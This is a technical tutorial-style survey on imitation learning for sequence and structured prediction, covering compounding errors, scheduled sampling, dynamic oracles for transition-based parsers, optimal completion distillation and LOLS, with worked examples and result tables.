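In practice, learners often can't represent the expert. A small model may have to copy a large one, or a parser may not see the context that its human annotators used. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical to assume that the learner can represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that without this assumption, error can again grow with output length $T$. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the model's and the expert's distributions over complete outputs, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outputs in common. If the best available model is at distance $\epsilon^2$ from the expert, log loss can select one at a distance of order $T\epsilon^2$, even with unlimited data.

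Suppose, for example, that model A matches the expert on all but 0.1% of outputs, but on those it gives every token half the probability that the expert does. If each of those outputs has 500 tokens, this adds $500 \ln 2 \approx 347$ to the log loss of each one, or about 0.35 on average over all outputs. Model B is slightly wrong on every output, which adds 0.3 on average. B therefore has the lower log loss, although A is almost always right.

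Whether this counts as a failure depends on the measure. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of complete outputs, which is the expected excess log loss. By that measure, the penalty for an imperfect set of models does not grow with output length. In the example, B is the better model under KL divergence, but someone who wants as many correct outputs as possible would still choose A.

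Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator that compares whole outputs and avoids the factor of $T$, but it takes too much computation to be practical. They also prove that minimising a sum of separate per-token losses cannot avoid the factor in general. However, the proof uses an example in which the best model's distance from the expert is only $2^{-T}$, so the result may matter little in practice.

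Querying the expert is not a complete remedy either. DAgger's guarantee, restated for this case in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024), weakens as the best available policy's error rises. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) gives an example with two steps and two policies in which training on the learner's own states can go wrong. The bad policy often visits a state that the good policy handles badly but almost never reaches. If training starts with the bad policy, most of the data come from that state, where the good policy looks worse, so every later round keeps the bad one. Still, DAgger held up better than behaviour cloning in the control experiments by Song and colleagues.

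The other threat is mistakes in the recordings. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider recordings from an expert that makes a random error with probability $\eta$ at each step, and aim to match the same expert without the errors. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with their length $T$ once $\eta$ is well above $1/T$. One reason is that long recordings are very rarely free of errors. With $\eta = 1\%$, 37% of 100-step recordings contain no error, but only about one in 23,000 does at 1,000 steps. However, an expert that recovers well from its own errors leaves useful examples of recovery in the recordings.

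### Scheduled sampling and its wrong targets

When nobody can be queried, one option is to show the learner its own mistakes and take the labels from the recorded outputs. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed this in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. At each position, the learner sees either the recorded previous token or the one it has just predicted, chosen at random. The probability of showing the recorded token starts near 1 and falls as training proceeds. The target is always the recorded next token.

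In tagging, this works much like DAgger, because the recorded tag is always the right target. In free text, a target can become wrong as soon as the learner's output is no longer aligned with the recording. Suppose the recorded sentence is "They sold the old house last year" and the learner leaves out "old". The table shows the case where the learner sees only its own words from then on.

| Learner's text so far | Recorded target | Sensible next word |
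|---|---|---|
| They sold the house | house | last |
| They sold the house last | last | year |
| They sold the house last year | year | (end of sentence) |

The shorter sentence is good, but every later target trains the learner to repeat words, as in "They sold the house house". Dynamic oracles correct these targets.

Ferenc Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, identified a more basic flaw. The objective is inconsistent, meaning that even a perfectly flexible learner with unlimited data would not recover the distribution of the recorded text. For example, half the outputs in a file might be "New York" and the other half "Los Angeles". When the learner chooses its own first word, it does so independently of the recording that supplies the target. It may write "New" when the recording says "Los Angeles", and it is then trained to follow "New" with "Angeles".

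If the learner sees the recorded first word with probability $p$, and training treats its own sampled words as fixed inputs, the best second-word distribution under this objective is

$$q(b \mid a) = p\,P(b \mid a) + (1-p)\,P(b)$$

where $P$ is the distribution in the file. At $p = 1/2$ the learner writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" a quarter of the time. At $p = 0$ it ignores its first word completely and does so half the time. Behaviour cloning, with $p = 1$, would learn the two names correctly.

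The flaw matters most when one input has several good outputs. If the input determines the output, a well-trained learner seldom departs from the recording, so it meets few wrong targets. In Bengio and colleagues' experiments on image captions, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU-4 score from 28.8 to 30.6, but always showing the learner its own words reduced the score to 11.2. Showing the learner a moderate share of its own words may therefore help, perhaps partly because noisy inputs discourage it from relying too heavily on the exact previous word. The benefit depends on the schedule, so it needs checking on finished outputs.

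### Do compounding errors matter in practice?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, tested this on open-ended text. They had language models continue either real text or text that the models had written themselves. If errors compound, the continuations of real text should be much better, and the gap should grow with the length of the prefix. In their experiments, the gap was limited and did not seem to grow with length, and the models often recovered from flawed prefixes. By contrast, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that errors accumulate during generation and lead to poorer text. They also showed that perplexity, the standard measure of prediction error on correct prefixes, does not reveal this.

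These results are less contradictory than they look, because they depend on the task and the measure. A wrong sum spoils the rest of a calculation, while a story can still read well after an odd sentence. But training on the learner's own outputs isn't always better for tasks with exact answers. When Sriraman and colleagues trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step, with a near-perfect expert, behaviour cloning learned fastest. Most of the methods that trained on the learner's own outputs also worked, but cloning could handle every error they could fix.

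The result was different on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 270-million-parameter model learned from a one-billion-parameter model that solved about 60% of the test problems. Every method that trained on the small model's own text did substantially better than behaviour cloning. This fits the theory, since a much smaller model probably can't represent its teacher. But those methods also used the teacher's token probabilities, while behaviour cloning used only the teacher's sampled text, so training on the small model's own text may not explain the whole difference.

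Collecting the right states does not guarantee that the learner will use them. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had a language model write a program that simulates a small chess-like game, which a planner then used to choose moves. The written rules left out a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces after 100 moves. This tiebreak decided about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of games between competent players. Each round of a DAgger-style experiment consisted of playing games with the current program, labelling the states using the true rules, and adding them to a growing dataset. After three rounds the dataset contained up to 11 examples of the tiebreak, but the model never added the rule to its program.

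A separate attempt with 54 real examples of the tiebreak also failed. When the written instructions included the rule, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt, and the planner won 53% of its games. It had won between 28% and 42% with the DAgger-trained programs, although 30 games from a single training run give only rough figures. Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages in a larger experiment of the same kind had never shown the correct values, which might have explained the model's failure. With corrected messages, all 12 new runs still missed the rule, though nine got almost everything else right.

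These experiments used a prompted model that rewrote code without changing its weights, so we can infer little from them about how well gradient training would have used the same examples. They do show why average accuracy can mislead, because in two of the three DAgger rounds the learner reached 99.4% to 99.7% accuracy on the collected data without learning the rule that decided many games.

### Comparing correct prefixes with the learner's own

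Before paying for an expert or building an oracle, it is worth checking whether the learner's own mistakes are the problem. This requires only held-out recordings and a way to score outputs.

In tagging, measuring the error rate twice on the same sentences can show whether errors spread. The learner's input includes the correct earlier tags the first time and its own predicted tags the second. If errors do not spread, the two rates should be about equal. If the second rate is far higher, as in Kääriäinen's example, errors are spreading.

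For text and programs, the recorded next token is not a fair target after the learner's own prefix, for the same reason that scheduled sampling goes wrong. The comparison should use finished outputs instead:

1. Choose a few cut points, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each recorded output.
2. Have the learner finish the output from the recorded prefix, and again from a prefix of the same length that it wrote itself.
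3. Score both with the loss that matters for the task. Where possible, leave out losses already certain at the cut.
4. Compare the two scores at each cut point, input by input.

| Recorded prefix | Learner's own prefix | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | About as poor | The learner predicts badly even in familiar states | More or cleaner recordings, or a larger learner |
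| Good | Much worse, increasingly so at later cuts | Early mistakes lead to later ones | An oracle or expert that can answer in the learner's states |
| Good | Nearly as good | Mistakes seldom spread | Behaviour cloning, checked on complete outputs |

A low success rate on long outputs does not show that errors spread. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, only 37% of 1,000-step outputs contain no mistakes, even if no mistake causes another. A low prediction error on recorded prefixes cannot replace the test either. In the walking task, Foster, Block and Misra found that log loss on held-out recordings tracked the learner's performance closely. Squared error tracked it less well, and some policies with nearly the same squared error performed very differently. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise recommends full runs of the task alongside validation loss.

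The comparison can exaggerate the damage from mistakes, because a recorded prefix may reveal part of the answer, as the first half of a correct proof shows which method works. To separate this help from the effect of mistakes, someone can check a sample of the learner's own prefixes and mark those that contain no mistakes. If the learner finishes these about as well as it finishes recorded ones, but does badly after a mistake, compounding errors are the likely cause. If it does badly even from its own correct prefixes, the recorded ones were probably helping it in other ways, and labels for its mistakes may not close the gap.

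## Computing the best action from the correct output

A learner that does badly because of its own mistakes needs labels for the states those mistakes lead to. A dataset of correct outputs can supply these labels if a program can compute, from any partial output, the next action that keeps the final loss as low as possible. This computation is exact and fast for several kinds of parser and for tasks scored by edit distance. For other tasks, people approximate it. Even exact labels may help little if the learner can't imitate them.

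### Static and dynamic oracles

The standard parsing rule can fail after a mistake because it turns each correct tree into one fixed sequence of actions. Goldberg and Nivre therefore call it a static oracle. A dynamic oracle covers every state and returns all of the best actions instead of one. Often several actions are equally good, even when the parser has made no mistakes. In "He wrote her a letter.", once the parser has linked "her" to "wrote", it can remove "her" from the stack at once or process "a" first. Both orders lead to the correct tree. The static oracle always processes "a" first, although removing "her" at once might be easier to learn.

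Goldberg and Nivre (2013), in *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles*, define the cost of an action as the loss it makes unavoidable:

$$C(s,a) = \min_{\hat y \in R(s,a)} \ell(y^*, \hat y) \;-\; \min_{\hat y \in R(s)} \ell(y^*, \hat y)$$

$R(s)$ is the set of outputs reachable before the action, and $R(s,a)$ is the set still reachable after it. At least one action always has zero cost, and the dynamic oracle returns every zero-cost action. The costs of the actions in a parse add up to its final loss, so each mistake is counted once, when the parser makes it. These costs are the differences that AggreVaTe estimates with roll-outs.

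### Counting the links an action loses

The formula compares the best trees reachable before and after an action, but there are far too many trees to list. For the parser introduced earlier, known as arc-eager, counting links (called arcs in the parsing literature) is enough. An undrawn link is still possible if both words are in the buffer, or if one is on the stack and the other is in the buffer, unless the dependent already has a head. The cost of an action is the number of correct links it makes impossible.

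| Action | Correct links that become impossible |
|---|---|
| SHIFT | Those between the next word and any word on the stack |
| LEFT-ARC | Those between the top word and any word in the buffer, except the link drawn |
| RIGHT-ARC | The next word's link to its true head, unless this is the link drawn, and its links to dependents on the stack |
| REDUCE | Those from the top word to dependents in the buffer |

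The 2013 paper is the better starting point for an implementation. The 2012 formulas for SHIFT and RIGHT-ARC also counted the loss of correct links to stack words that already had a wrong head. An earlier mistake had already made those links impossible, so the formulas counted their loss twice.

The table below traces the parse of "He wrote her a letter." from the point where the parser should link "her" to "wrote" but takes SHIFT instead. It gives each action's cost, with a dash for illegal actions, and omits the artificial root at the bottom of the stack.

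| Stack | Next word | SHIFT | LEFT-ARC | RIGHT-ARC | REDUCE | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrote | her | 1 | – | 0 | 3 | SHIFT (the mistake) |
| wrote, her | a | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | SHIFT |
| wrote, her, a | letter | 2 | 0 | 2 | – | LEFT-ARC |
| wrote, her | letter | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | LEFT-ARC |
| wrote | letter | 1 | – | 0 | 2 | RIGHT-ARC |
| wrote, letter | . | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | REDUCE |
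| wrote | . | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | RIGHT-ARC |

Only the mistake causes a loss. The LEFT-ARC in the fourth row creates the wrong link from "letter" to "her" described earlier, but it causes no further loss. In the second row, the parser could equally well have made "a" the head of "her". The static oracle causes two further losses by choosing SHIFT in the fourth row and again at the full stop.

### When links compete

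Counting links one at a time works only if links that are possible individually are also possible together. Goldberg and Nivre call a parser arc-decomposable if it can draw any set of links together whenever each link is still possible on its own and all of them could belong to one tree with no crossing links. They prove that the arc-eager, hybrid and easy-first parsers have this property.

The popular arc-standard parser does not meet the condition. It draws links only between the top two words on the stack, then removes the dependent. Suppose the stack holds $a$, $b$ and $c$, with $c$ on top, and the correct tree has links from $c$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $a$. The parser can draw either link, but not both. Drawing the link from $c$ to $b$ removes $b$ before it can be linked to $a$. To draw the link from $b$ to $a$, the parser must first remove $c$ by making it a dependent of $b$, which rules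 out the link from $c$ to $b$. A count of individually possible links would miss this conflict.

*A Tabular Method for Dynamic Oracles in Transition-Based Parsing* (Goldberg, Sartorio and Satta, 2014) solves the problem with dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. The algorithm collapses the unread words into the largest correct pieces of tree that the parser can build without touching the stack. It then fills in a table with the lowest loss for every way of combining the stack with these pieces. Running the algorithm before and after an action shows exactly how much the action raises the lowest achievable loss.

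The running time grows with the cube of the number of items on the stack and pieces in the buffer, but in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-parsed newspaper text, that number averages only 0.29 times the number of words. Training took 2.3 times as long as with a static oracle, and about eight times as long for a more flexible parser called LR-spine.

Researchers have derived exact oracles for many other parsers. *A non-projective greedy dependency parser with bidirectional LSTMs* (2017) uses one for a parser that can draw crossing links. *Discontinuous Constituency Parsing with a Stack-Free Transition System and a Dynamic Oracle* (2019) derives one for trees of nested phrases, including phrases interrupted by other words. The main drawback of the approach is that each new set of actions needs its own derivation and proof.

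### What the parsers gained

Training with a dynamic oracle is close to DAgger, but it updates the learner after every decision and doesn't store a dataset. In each state, the program compares the learner's preferred action with the zero-cost actions. It adjusts the learner's weights only if the preferred action isn't among them, moving the weights away from that action and towards the zero-cost action the learner scores highest. The parser then usually carries out its own choice, even if it was wrong. In the 2013 experiments, it followed its wrong choices 90% of the time after the first pass through the data, and in tests of other settings, following them early and often generally gave better results.

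The table gives labelled attachment scores, the percentage of words for which the parser finds both the right head and the right type of link. The CoNLL 2007 treebanks cover ten languages, including Arabic, Basque, Chinese and English.

| Parser | Test data | Static oracle | Dynamic oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-eager (2012) | Penn Treebank | 87.7 | 88.7 |
| Arc-eager (2013) | CoNLL 2007, average | 74.7 | 76.0 |
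| Hybrid (2013) | CoNLL 2007, average | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| Arc-standard (2014) | Penn Treebank | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Arc-standard (2014) | CoNLL 2007, average | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| LR-spine (2014) | Penn Treebank | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| LR-spine (2014) | CoNLL 2007, average | 74.5 | 76.4 |

The gains are modest but consistent. In 2013, the arc-eager parser improved on all ten languages, by 0.3 points (Italian) to 2.8 points (English). The gains don't slow the parser at test time, because only training uses the oracle. Beam search, which keeps several partial parses at once, brings larger gains but slows the parser roughly in proportion to the number it keeps. Goldberg and Nivre put the gap between greedy and search-based parsers at 2 to 3 points, so better training closes much of it.

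Some of the improvement could come from accepting several correct actions instead of one, rather than from letting the parser explore its mistakes. Goldberg and Nivre (2012) measured the two effects separately for the arc-eager parser. On the Penn Treebank, accepting every correct action raised the score by 0.1 points, and exploring mistakes added another 0.9. Accepting more correct actions had the larger effect for the arc-standard parser, where Goldberg, Sartorio and Satta gained 0.7 points from it and 0.4 from exploring mistakes. Accepting several correct actions is therefore worth trying first, since it is simpler and does not require a complete dynamic oracle.

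These parsers used linear classifiers with hand-designed features. Ballesteros, Goldberg and colleagues found in *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack LSTM Parser* (2016) that dynamic oracles also improved a neural parser.

The basic method only distinguishes zero from non-zero cost, so it treats losing one link and losing three as equally bad. *Learning to Search for Dependencies* (2015) instead trains on the cost of each action. Whether this helps may depend on the learning algorithm. In early trials by Goldberg and Nivre, using costs improved one family of algorithms, but the results were still significantly worse than those of a simpler algorithm that did not use them.

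Computed costs can also train a parser or tagger that uses beam search. Older methods stop or start again when the correct output drops out of the beam, so they never train the learner on what follows its own consecutive mistakes. Negrinho, Gormley and Gordon (2018), in *Learning Beam Search Policies via Imitation Learning*, rank every candidate by the lowest loss it can still lead to, so training can continue with whatever is left in the beam. They also prove a no-regret guarantee like DAgger's.

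### Every optimal next letter

Optimal completion distillation, which Sabour and colleagues use for speech recognition, is the edit-distance counterpart of dynamic oracles for parsing. Given a target text and any partial text the model has written, it finds every next token that still allows the lowest possible edit distance.

It starts from the standard table for computing edit distance. In its example, the target is SUNDAY and the model has written SATRAPY. Each row adds a letter of the model's text, and each column adds a letter of the target. Each entry is the smallest number of edits that turns the model's text up to that row into the target up to that column.

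| Written so far | (empty) | S | SU | SUN | SUND | SUNDA | SUNDAY | Best next letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | S |
| S | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | U |
| SA | 2 | **1** | **1** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | U, N |
| SAT | 3 | **2** | **2** | **2** | 3 | 4 | 4 | U, N, D |
| SATR | 4 | **3** | **3** | **3** | **3** | 4 | 5 | U, N, D, A |
| SATRA | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **3** | 4 | Y |
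| SATRAP | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **4** | **4** | Y, end |
| SATRAPY | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | **4** | end |

Each entry is the smallest of three numbers: the entry above plus 1, the entry to the left plus 1, and the entry diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 if the two new letters differ. The lowest entries in each row are in bold. Each marks a place in the target from which the model can continue, and the best next letter from there is the target letter that follows. After SA, for example, A can count as an extra letter, in which case the model continues with U, or as a wrong U, in which case it continues with N. Either way, the final distance can be as low as 1.

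Any way of editing the finished text into the target passes through every row of the table, and the number of edits never falls along the way, so no ending can require fewer edits than the lowest entry in the current row. Copying the rest of the target from a bold entry requires exactly that many.

Any other letter raises the lowest achievable distance by exactly 1. A single mistake therefore adds at most 1 to the final distance if the best possible ending follows, so $u = 1$ in DAgger's bound, as in tagging under Hamming loss.

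During training, the model generates a complete output, and the target at each position gives equal probability to all the optimal next tokens. The model conditions only on prefixes it has generated itself, and it needs no preliminary training on recorded outputs. The table used to find these tokens usually adds little to the neural network's computing time, and it replaces the roll-outs that SEARNN needs.

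Sabour and colleagues tested the method on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*:

| Training method | Letter errors | Word errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outputs only | 3.6% | 10.6% |
| Scheduled sampling, tuned | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| Model's own text, recorded letter at the same position as target | 12.1% | 35.6% |
| Model's own text, one optimal letter (leading to the shortest output) | 3.8% | 12.7% |
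| Model's own text, one optimal letter (best match in number of words) | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| Model's own text, all optimal letters | 3.1% | 9.3% |

The last four methods train only on text the model has written, so the differences in their results come from the targets. Copying the recorded letter by position gave an error rate more than three times that of ordinary training. Computing the right targets fixed this, and training on all of them worked better than picking one by either rule. On Librispeech, a larger collection of audiobook recordings, the method reduced the word error rate from 5.7% to 4.5% on the clearer speech and from 15.4% to 13.3% on the rest.

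Speech recognition suits the method because a recording usually has one correct transcript. The same calculation can be done for translation, but edit distance from a single reference is a poor measure of translation quality, and the "optimal" word may be wrong for the sentence the model has begun.

### When exact computation is too hard

Many combinations of output and loss have no known shortcut of this kind. The simplest substitute is a hand-written rule. Goldberg and Nivre describe a 2011 experiment in which Jinho Choi and Martha Palmer repeatedly ran a parser on its own training sentences and used an adapted static oracle to label the states it reached. The labels were not guaranteed to be optimal, but accuracy still rose by about 0.5 points for English and almost 2 for Czech. A rough rule can therefore help, but not reliably. Goldberg and Nivre report that earlier attempts to train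 dependency parsers with SEARN seem to have failed, and they consider static oracles unlikely to work well as the expert in SEARN.

Finding the best action by search requires less knowledge of the particular parser. A program can try each action, look for a good way to finish the output, and keep the actions that lead to the lowest loss. If it misses the best ending, it may rank a good action below a bad one, so the quality of the labels depends on how much computation is available for the search. *Parsing Universal Dependency Treebanks using Neural Networks and Search-Based Oracle* (2015) reports improvements similar to those from a dynamic oracle, using a search that works for any set of parser actions, including sets with a swap action, which reorders words so that the parser can produce crossing links. The paper tests the parser on 19 treebanks.

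A third option is to train a model to act as the oracle. In *Approximate Dynamic Oracle for Dependency Parsing with Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Vu and Kuhn (2018) train a neural network to predict how good each action is, using rewards modelled on exact dynamic oracles. The network then supplies labels for the parser. Its task is much easier than parsing because its input includes the correct tree. Parsers trained this way beat those trained with static oracles for several sets of actions. A parser can also be trained without an oracle, using the score of the finished tree. Fried and Klein (2018), in *Policy Gradient as a Proxy for Dynamic Oracles in Constituency Parsing*, found that this typically recovers a substantial fraction of a dynamic oracle's gain.

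Any oracle needs testing before training starts. Sheffield NLP recommends running the expert alone to produce complete outputs and checking that their loss is zero, or close to zero if the expert is known to be suboptimal. This catches many programming errors, but a static oracle would also pass, so a better test also starts from states that a half-trained learner has reached. On very short inputs, a program can find the best actions by trying every possible ending, then compare them with the oracle's.

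Sheffield NLP suggests using a worse oracle when a good one is too slow, and spending the time saved on more rounds of training. This is easiest to justify when the learner can improve on its expert, as it can with LOLS.

### When the best action is too hard to learn

In "I saw the man with the telescope", the oracle attaches "with" to "saw" or to "man" depending on the recorded tree, but the learner can't determine from the sentence which is right. In *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, He, Daumé and Eisner (2012) consider this problem and a related one, where the state contains enough information but the learner's model is too simple to use it. In both cases DAgger's guarantee is weak, because even the best available policy often disagrees with the oracle.

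Their remedy, called coaching, is to replace the oracle's action with one that is nearly as good but easier for the learner. In round $i$, the coach's label for state $s$ is

$$\tilde\pi_i(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\lambda_i \cdot \text{score}_i(s,a) - L(s,a)\right]$$

where $L(s,a)$ is the loss of the action and $\text{score}_i(s,a)$ measures how strongly the current learner prefers it. With $\lambda_i = 0$ the coach simply names the oracle's action. A larger $\lambda_i$ gives more weight to the learner's preference.

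Suppose action A has loss 0 and score 0.1, B has loss 0.2 and score 0.6, and C has loss 1 and score 0.3. With $\lambda_i = 1$, the values of $\lambda_i \cdot \text{score} - \text{loss}$ are 0.1, 0.4 and −0.7, so the coach recommends B. Lowering $\lambda_i$ to 0.37 changes them to about 0.04, 0.02 and −0.89, so the coach recommends A.

The rest of the procedure is the same as in DAgger. The first round uses the oracle's labels because no learner has been trained yet. In their experiments, He and colleagues then set $\lambda$ to 1 and divided it by $e \approx 2.72$ after each round, so the coach in the example would switch from B to A after one round.

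The guarantee has the same form as DAgger's, but it depends on the best available policy's error in imitating the coach instead of the oracle. This error may be smaller, since the coach's actions are easier to imitate. The advantage should fade over many rounds, however, because $\lambda$ shrinks so fast that the coach's actions soon become almost the same as the oracle's. Most of the dataset then consists of labels that are about as hard to imitate as the oracle's, so any lasting benefit would have to come from the easier labels in the early rounds.

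He and colleagues tested coaching on a classifier that repeatedly chooses which feature of an example to acquire next, where each feature has a cost. The oracle has access to the example's class, so it can choose features that point to the right answer from the start. At that stage the learner has little information to tell examples apart, so the oracle's choices are very hard to imitate. On three datasets, of radar signals, handwritten digits and image segments, coaching balanced accuracy and cost better than DAgger in almost all settings. On the digits, DAgger improved sharply in the second round, while coaching improved more slowly and steadily and ended higher. Both remained far below the oracle, since coaching gives the learner neither new information nor a richer model.

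In parsing, $L(s,a)$ can be the number of links an action loses. If $\lambda$ is very small, the coach always picks a best action and uses the learner's preference only to break ties. Goldberg and Nivre's training procedure does this, and they note the similarity. Larger values of $\lambda$ make sense when some actions are only slightly worse than the best, as in the feature-buying task. With edit distance, every suboptimal letter adds a full edit, so there are no near-optimal letters for a coach to choose.

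## Improving on a suboptimal reference policy

Many projects have only a suboptimal reference policy, such as a hand-written rule, a search with a short time limit or the system already in use. LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2015, can do much better than its reference, provided a loss function can score any finished output.

### How LOLS works

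LOLS takes one training example at a time. For an output of $T$ decisions, it does the following at each position $t$ from 0 to $T-1$:

1. Let the current learner make the first $t$ decisions.
2. Try every legal action in the state reached.
3. After each action, let a single policy finish the output. This is the reference with probability $\beta$ and the current learner otherwise.
4. Score each finished output. The cost of an action is its loss minus the loss of the best action tried.

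LOLS then updates the learner with the $T$ states and their lists of costs, and moves on to the next example. In theory the final policy is a random choice among the learners from all rounds, but in practice keeping the latest one is enough.

With $\beta = 1$, LOLS is almost identical to AggreVaTe. With $\beta = 0$, it ignores the reference and becomes reinforcement learning, which is much harder. SEARN also mixes policies in its roll-outs, but it draws a new one for every decision, so it can switch back and forth between policies within one output. Chang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and found that the exact value made little difference.

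### Why the learner should roll in

Chang and colleagues justify the learner's roll-in with a problem that has only two decisions. The options for the second decision depend on the first:

| First action | Possible second actions and their losses |
|---|---|
| a | c: 0, d: 10 |
| b | e: 100, f: 0 |

The reference policy is optimal. It takes a and then c, and it would take f in the state after b. If it does both the roll-in and the roll-out, training examples come from the start and from the state after a, but never from the state after b. At the start, a and b both appear to cost 0, because the reference would follow b with f.

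A learner that starts with b therefore makes no mistakes on its training data. But it has not learned to prefer f to e, and if it picks between them at random, its expected loss is 50. Letting the learner do some of the roll-outs does not reliably solve this, because even if a roll-out passes through the state after b, LOLS-style training collects costs only in states that the roll-in reaches. When the learner does the roll-in, it reaches the state after b as soon as it starts choosing b, and training then compares e with f directly.

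### Why a poor reference should not do every roll-out

A second example has a suboptimal reference. The losses below use 0.1 for a quantity that Chang and colleagues leave as a small $\epsilon$.

| First action | Then c | Then d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.9 |
| b | 1.1 | 0 |

The reference takes a and then c, for a loss of 1, and it would also take c after b. The learner's features are the same after a and after b, so it has to choose the same second action in both cases.

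If the reference finishes every output, action a appears to lead to a loss of 1 and action b to a loss of 1.1, so the learner chooses a. In the next state it finds that d is better than c. It ends up with a loss of 0.9, slightly better than the reference. Changing only its first action would reduce the loss to 0, but the learner never discovers this in training because the reference always takes c after b.

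Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether the reference or the learner completes the sequence. Once the learner knows to take d, action a has an average cost of 0.95 and b has an average cost of 0.55, so the learner switches to b. In this example, any $\beta$ below 0.9 is enough to produce the switch.

In the earlier ridge-road example, AggreVaTe underestimated the cost of a risky action because the expert could finish the trip more safely than the learner. Here, relying on the reference overestimates the cost of a good action because the reference finishes less well than the learner would. Both errors come from measuring the cost-to-go of a policy other than the one used at test time.

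### What the theorem guarantees

A policy is locally optimal if no one-step deviation improves it. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average of the learners from $N$ rounds, and let $d^t_{\bar\pi}$ be the distribution of states it reaches at position $t$. Chang and colleagues prove that

$$\beta\big(J(\bar\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{ref}})\big)+(1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(J(\bar\pi)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_{\bar\pi}}\big[Q^{\bar\pi}(s,\pi)\big]\Big)\leq T\delta_N$$

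The part weighted by $\beta$ is the learner's regret to the reference. The part weighted by $1-\beta$ adds up what the learner could save at each position by changing its decisions there and nowhere else. On the right, $\delta_N$ is the training error. Write $\hat\pi_i$ for the learner in round $i$ and $Q^{\text{mix}}_i$ for the cost-to-go when the mixture of reference and learner finishes. Then $\delta_N$ is the average, over all rounds and all the states $s$ that each learner visits, of

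$$Q^{\text{mix}}_i(s,\hat\pi_i)-(1-\beta)\min_a Q^{\hat\pi_i}(s,a)-\beta\min_a Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a)$$

If the reference is optimal, the regret to it cannot be negative, so a small $\delta_N$ means the learner is close to the reference and close to locally optimal. If the reference is poor, the regret can be negative, which leaves room for savings. For example, suppose $\beta = 0.5$, the reference has a loss of 10, the learner has a loss of 4 and the right side is zero. The savings at the individual positions could then still add up to 6, although the learner has already cut the reference's loss by more than half.

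The right side need not shrink to zero, however long training lasts. Suppose that action A leads to a loss of 0 if the reference finishes the output and 1 if the learner does, and that action B does the opposite. With $\beta = 0.5$ both actions have an expected loss of 0.5, but $\delta_N$ compares them with the best action for each policy separately, which has a loss of 0. When $\beta = 1$ the reference always finishes, so this gap disappears. Mixing can therefore do some harm when the reference is already nearly optimal.

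Reaching a local optimum can also require a number of updates proportional to $2^T$ in the worst case. Chang and colleagues show this for any algorithm that repeatedly changes one decision of its policy, even if it is given the exact loss of every such change.

Their proof uses policies that ignore the input and take action 0 or 1 at each position, so that a string of $T$ bits describes each policy. For $T = 3$, the losses could be:

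| Policy | 000 | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 | 010, 100, 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

An algorithm that starts at 000 and always takes the best single change needs four updates to reach 110, going through 001, 011 and 111. The two policies differ in only two bits, but both two-step routes between them pass through a policy with a loss of 9. The longest winding path of this kind grows in proportion to $2^T$. The same bound applies to LOLS. The construction doesn't work for Hamming loss, and Chang and colleagues leave open which other problems are easier.

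### Results with good and bad references

The most informative experiment is on dependency parsing, using the hybrid parser and the Penn Treebank, and it compares three reference policies. The optimal one was Goldberg and Nivre's dynamic oracle. The suboptimal one was the default before dynamic oracles were introduced, and it guessed when the right action was not obvious. The bad one always took an arbitrary legal action. The scores are the percentage of words whose head the trained parser found correctly.

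| Roll-in | Roll-out | Optimal reference | Suboptimal | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Reference | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Learner | Mixture (LOLS) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner | Learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| Reference | Reference | 87.2 | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| Reference | Mixture | 89.7 | 87.2 | 65.4 |
| Reference | Learner | 88.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| SEARN | SEARN | 84.0 | 81.1 | 63.4 |

LOLS loses only 1.1 points when an arbitrary reference replaces an optimal one, while the method in which the reference does every roll-out loses 14.9. With an optimal reference, the two methods differ by 0.2 points. This difference is probably noise, since the three scores for the method in which the learner does both the roll-in and the roll-out vary by 0.7 points, even though the reference plays no part in it.

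With the suboptimal reference, LOLS came within half a point of the best result with the dynamic oracle. Someone building an unusual parser might reasonably try LOLS with a rough rule as the reference before deriving a new oracle and proving it correct.

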